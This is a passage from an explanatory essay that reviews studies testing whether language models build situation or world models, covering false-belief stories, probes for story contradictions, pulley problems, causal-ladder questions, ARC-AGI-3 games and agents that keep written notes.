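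Rivière and colleagues gave such stories, along with factual questions like the one about the shovel, to two families of open models, Olmo2 and Pythia, at many points during training. Olmo2 was trained on roughly ten times as much text as Pythia. On questions about beliefs, the Pythia models of all sizes and the smallest Olmo2 model did no better than chance. The two larger Olmo2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, did better, but only late in training. The 13-billion-parameter model generally learned to report where an object was before it learned to report where someone believed it was, and its answers about the object's actual location were more accurate. One would expect this order if tracking beliefs builds on a model of the scene, but it is weak evidence because a shortcut based on words might also be easier to learn for locations than for beliefs.

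The model's errors are more informative. Marta moved the wine herself, so she always knows where it is. Yet when the story ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the 13-billion-parameter model favoured the garage, which is wrong. The researchers estimate that the word "thinks" multiplied the odds of the wrong location by about 9 (2^3.19), and that David's absence multiplied them by about another 2.5 (2^1.35), although his absence has no bearing on what Marta knows. The model also tended to name Marta when asked who had first put the wine in the garage, the fact on which David's false belief depends.

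Mimicry could explain the effect of "thinks". Writers often use the word when a character is about to be proved wrong, so it may suggest a mistake whoever the character is. It is less clear why David's absence would affect a pure mimic. The model seems to represent that somebody in the story has out-of-date information, without firmly linking this to David. Its situation model, if it can be called that, contains most of the facts but mixes up which characters they apply to.

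Children under about four also get these stories wrong, typically by saying that David will look in the fridge. The Olmo2 models made the same mistake when the last sentence described where David looked without mentioning what he thought. But the error about Marta has no obvious counterpart in children. Further training after the main phase made the 13-billion-parameter model better at predicting where David would look, but did not remove the effect of "thinks". Current commercial models are far larger, so these results don't show that they would confuse David and Marta.

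### The vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger

A reader with a situation model should notice when a story contradicts itself. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 25 pairs of stories, 18 of them from earlier research on human readers. Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries in both versions of the title story, but in one she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years, and in the other she has never worried about her diet.

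The researchers trained linear probes to tell coherent stories from incoherent ones, using the network's activity at the end of the sentence about the cheeseburger. They tested each probe on stories excluded from its training, so it could not succeed merely by associating the word "vegetarian" with incoherence. They also probed the activity at the end of the story and asked each model to rate the story's coherence from 1 to 7. The table gives each method's accuracy in separating the two kinds of story, where guessing would give 50%.

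| Model | Probe at the contradiction | Probe at the end | Model's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 85% | 67% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 94% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 80% | 68% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 96% | 82% | 71% |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 8B | 85% | 60% | 52% |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 84% | 63% | 74% |

The probes detected the contradiction better than any of the models' ratings did. The last two models in the table write out their reasoning before they answer, but they still did worse than the probes. One of them flagged a harmless detail as odd, namely that a man who goes for walks also does other exercise.

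De Langis and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop between the contradiction and the end. The network may lose the information, or the information may stay stored at the earlier words, where the network can still access it. The second seems more likely for the two smaller Qwen models, since their ratings were more accurate than the probe at the end of the story and so must have used information from somewhere else. Either way, a network can register a contradiction without its output showing it, so testing only its ratings would underestimate what it had registered.

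It is less clear what the probes detect. Ordering a cheeseburger after ten years as a vegetarian is unexpected but not impossible. De Langis and colleagues therefore added a third version, in which the order makes sense because a woman, Joan, had overheard people talking about a vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. Probes separated incoherent from coherent stories with 80% to 92% accuracy, but incoherent from explained stories with only 41% to 64%. The researchers conclude that the models may be tracking what usually happens in stories instead of building a situation model.

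However, their other figures do not fit that explanation well. If the networks were tracking unexpectedness, a probe should easily tell the explained stories from the ordinary coherent ones, in which the order is no surprise, but the probes were right only 43% to 54% of the time. With so few stories, the models' internal response to an explained contradiction remains unclear. In earlier experiments, even human readers slowed down at such contradictions, and an explanation reduced the effect without removing it.

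The probes were also generally better at detecting an event that clashes with its setting, such as a rainstorm in the desert, than a person who acts out of character. A model can learn that deserts are dry from any large collection of text, but it can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from this story. This difference would be expected from mimicry, which depends on what is typical. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, likewise found that language models relied too much on typical cases when interpreting verb forms that show whether an event is finished or still going on.

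People took about the same time to read the crucial sentence in both types of story (1.97 and 1.91 seconds). But de Langis and colleagues did not test whether the contradiction itself slowed readers equally in both types, so people may share some of the models' bias. The results also cover only open models from 2024 and 2025, and larger models clearly did better. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave coherent stories an average of 6.3 and incoherent ones 6.0, while the version with 70 billion gave them 6.5 and 4.6.

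### Pulleys that lift nothing

A reader can notice that a story contradicts itself without working out what an action would do. *LLM world models are mental* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025) tested language models on the second skill with pulley systems, which psychologists have long used to study how people imagine machines in motion. The mechanical advantage of a pulley system is how many times it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With an advantage of 2, someone pulls half as hard but has to pull twice as much rope.

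The language models received each system as drawing code, which gave the position of every rope and pulley. In the first study, the correct answer was always a whole number from 1 to 5. Versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were right 23% to 26% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. But they gave higher estimates for systems with more pulleys, and mostly ignored irrelevant details such as rope thickness. Counting pulleys is a reasonable heuristic, but it fails when a pulley only changes the rope's direction, and the researchers deliberately included such pulleys.

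The second study paired each working system with a jumble of the same parts. The models picked the working system 81% of the time, though their explanations were often wrong. One of GPT-4's explanations was that the working system had more pulleys, when both had three. *LLMs have "mental" models* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025), an earlier version of the research, reported only these two studies and concluded that language models may construct hidden world models that their explanations do not reflect.

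A third study suggested that this conclusion was too generous. The researchers replaced the jumble with a system whose parts were neatly connected but passed no force to the weight, and asked which system would need less force on the rope to move the weight. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus together were right 51% of the time. GPT-4o alone was right 55% of the time, slightly better than chance, so the researchers checked whether it understood some of the systems. If it did, it should have chosen correctly on those regardless of which side the working system was on. But it was no more likely to get a pair right in one arrangement if it had got that pair right in the other.

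An AI system with a model of the pulleys would follow the rope and find that nothing pulls on the weight. One that relied on the number of parts and a tidy appearance would do well in the second study and no better than chance in the third, as happened here. Still, the question was somewhat misleading because it implied that both pulley systems would move the block. Most people would also struggle to answer it from drawing code without sketching it. Robertson and Wolff did not test people on the same problems, so the results do not show how much worse the models were than people. The results are also a poor guide to newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra, which works on much harder problems in theoretical physics.

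### Causal questions with nothing to recite

Another weakness of questions about real causes is that a model may have read the answers. A test can avoid this by using invented words. Suppose that half of all daxes are warm and the rest are cold. In the first version of the story, warmth makes a dax hum and also makes it spin. In the second, warmth makes it hum, and the humming makes it spin. Nothing else makes daxes hum or spin, unless someone interferes. The versions differ in what makes a dax spin, but in both, warm daxes hum and spin, and cold ones do neither.

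| Question | Warmth causes both | Humming causes spinning |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sees a dax humming. How likely is it to be spinning? | 100% | 100% |
| Someone picks a dax at random and makes it hum. How likely is it to spin? | 50% | 100% |
| A dax is humming and spinning. Would it have been spinning if someone had stopped it humming? | Yes | No |

The three questions correspond to the three rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation: observation, intervention and counterfactual. A system that had learned only that humming and spinning go together would give the answers in the last column for both stories. It would answer all three questions correctly for the second story but only one for the first, so a fair test needs both stories. A system that represented the causes would change only its answers to the last two questions when the story changed.

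An early benchmark of this kind was *CLadder* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each gives a few variables, the causal links between them and some probabilities. Some questions are about familiar subjects, and others use invented words. GPT-4 got 62% right, with almost the same score on all three rungs. When prompted to identify the causes, decide which type of question it was, write down a formula and then calculate, it got 83% of the observational questions right, 67% of the interventional ones and 62% of the counterfactual ones.

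Invented words made hardly any difference to GPT-4's score, so reciting causal facts cannot have been its main method. Its lower scores on the higher rungs may mean that it did not understand interventions, but they may also reflect calculation errors, since questions on higher rungs often need longer formulas and each extra step is a chance to make a mistake. Many people who understand that a barometer does not cause storms would fail such calculations too. To separate the two explanations, a tester needs questions like those about the daxes, where the arithmetic is trivial and only the causes matter.

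GPT-4's scores are out of date, since current models can do far more difficult calculations, but the design has a limitation that better models do not remove. The question states what causes what, so a correct answer shows that a system can use a causal model it is given, not that it could have found out about the humming by itself.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can do that. It consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and their designers tried to make each one different from existing games and from the others. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

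Trying keys at random rarely works, because the designers rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. The scoring also penalises trial and error. If a fairly good human player needs h actions for a level and the system needs a, its score for the level is roughly

(h / a)²

So a system that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Harder levels count for more. A system that discovers the rules early and plans with them will score well, while one that keeps guessing will score close to zero even if it eventually wins.

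In March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, report how quickly this changed. The table's last column covers tests in which the developer's software kept the model's earlier reasoning available between moves.

| Model | Standard set-up | With earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | |
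| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Earlier models' mistakes were often the kind we would expect from mimicry. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that these models sometimes mistook a new game for one they knew from training. At other times they saw what an action did but missed the general rule, much as a person might notice that a key turned one block but not that it turned every block of that colour. They could also win a level and carry nothing over to the next. A player like this knows some facts about the present situation but has no world model of the game.

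GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves, according to ARC Prize. Research & Development World reports that in a run where it kept its earlier reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed, and on average about half as many. This is strong evidence of an inner model, because each key press is an intervention, and a player who needs so few must be predicting the results of most of the presses it doesn't make.

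The newer models had to find out the rules of the private games during play because they had never seen those games. Developers may, however, have trained them on large numbers of similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. A Gemini 3 model used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned the code or the benchmark. Such training could well have taught the newer models how to explore a game efficiently, but people also come to the games with experience of other games.

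The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but by this it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. A typical person would fail some of them. The people were also members of the public seeing each game for the first time, and they may not have been trying to save moves, so GPT-6 Astra's advantage in efficiency may partly reflect caution. Still, it is no longer true that people easily solve games that defeat every machine.

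The games provide less evidence about counterfactual reasoning. Some have an undo key that restores the previous state, and recorded games replay identically. A player can therefore find out what another move would have done by undoing the last one and trying it. Nobody can do that with a patient who has died after a treatment, so a perfect score on these games does not show that a system can answer counterfactual questions about such a case.

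### Whether a model in written notes is the system's own

In the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, a language model can carry forward only the notes it writes between moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under this restriction at its highest reasoning setting. When its earlier reasoning was kept, it scored 96.7% even at its lowest setting. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the score to the software around the model, called a harness.

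This seems mistaken, at least about where the understanding came from. As ARC Prize describes it, the software preserves the model's reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. It does not add any information about the games. A person who forgot everything after each move except a few written notes would also play badly, and nobody would say that curing the forgetting had solved the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model had got past the first level of one game in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The notes these models write apparently leave out some of what they have worked out.

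Other set-ups give the model part of the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers, who built software around language models after seeing three of the public games. With one of these set-ups, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The people who designed the strategy may have supplied some of the understanding of the first game.

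*Injecting Context via Situation Working Memory for Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) falls somewhere in between. Its method, based directly on the psychologists' theory, makes a language model write out the situation as it reads. The model fills in five headings chosen by humans: first the time, place and people involved, then the causes and intentions. It turns these into short statements, adds them to the text, and reasons from the result.

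To show why this might help, they adapted an old memory experiment similar to the one with the turtles. "The girl was given a complete pedicure at the chiropodist's" describes much the same event as a pedicure *by* the chiropodist, but having her handbag stolen *at* the chiropodist's is quite different from having it stolen *by* the chiropodist. The task was to pick the two sentences that are easy to confuse. Eleven graduate students were right 89% of the time, and the language models did considerably worse. Writing out the situation first raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 20.8 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini's by 8.3. On a test of 24 items, those gains would be only five and two more correct answers.

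The method also helped on tests of logical reasoning. On ProofWriter, which asks whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules, GPT-4o-mini got 39% right when it answered directly, 44% when it reasoned step by step, and 64% with the situation written out. On a test about fictional characters, the figures were 58%, 73% and 79%. Some of the gain may come from the extra steps rather than the situation model.

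The largest reported gain needs a similar correction, because ordinary training had made the model worse. After training on examples with written-out situations, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 76% on another logic test, 38 points more than after ordinary training. With no training on the test, it scored 62%, or 74% when its instructions included two worked examples.

If a system does better because it has written out the situation, the notes are serving partly as a situation model. Whether such notes are part of the system resembles an old question about people. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a notebook can be part of someone's mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address and sets off, much as other people would recall it.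 He always carries the notebook and trusts what is written in it.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent with something like Otto's notebook. The agent plays the ARC-AGI-3 games using a language model whose parameters do not change as it plays. It tests a hypothesis with a few actions, then writes the result to a file. The files contain confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs, and they remain available after the earlier conversation is gone. The agent scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. Everything it learns about a game is in its files or the current conversation, so if it has a world model of the game at all, a good part of that model is written down. It also found the rules itself, unlike a system given a ready-made strategy.

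A record of everything that happened would not be enough. According to Faisal, the winners of the competition's paper prize gave a language model a complete history of what it had seen and done, which it could search by writing code. Like the tape that stores every move of the counter on the line, this history contains all the evidence about the rules but doesn't state them, so the language model has to supply them.

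People can read and change written notes, unlike a network's internal activity, but reading them doesn't show whether they guide behavior. GPT-4 chose the working pulley system and gave a false reason for it, so its written explanation cannot have guided the choice. To test whether an agent relies on its notes, an experimenter could change one confirmed rule in its file, for instance from "red blocks stop the player" to "the player can push red blocks", and leave the game as it was. If the agent relies on the file, it should plan a route through the red blocks and correct the rule when the first one does not move. If it plays exactly as before, the file only describes the game, and whatever model guides the agent's moves is somewhere else.
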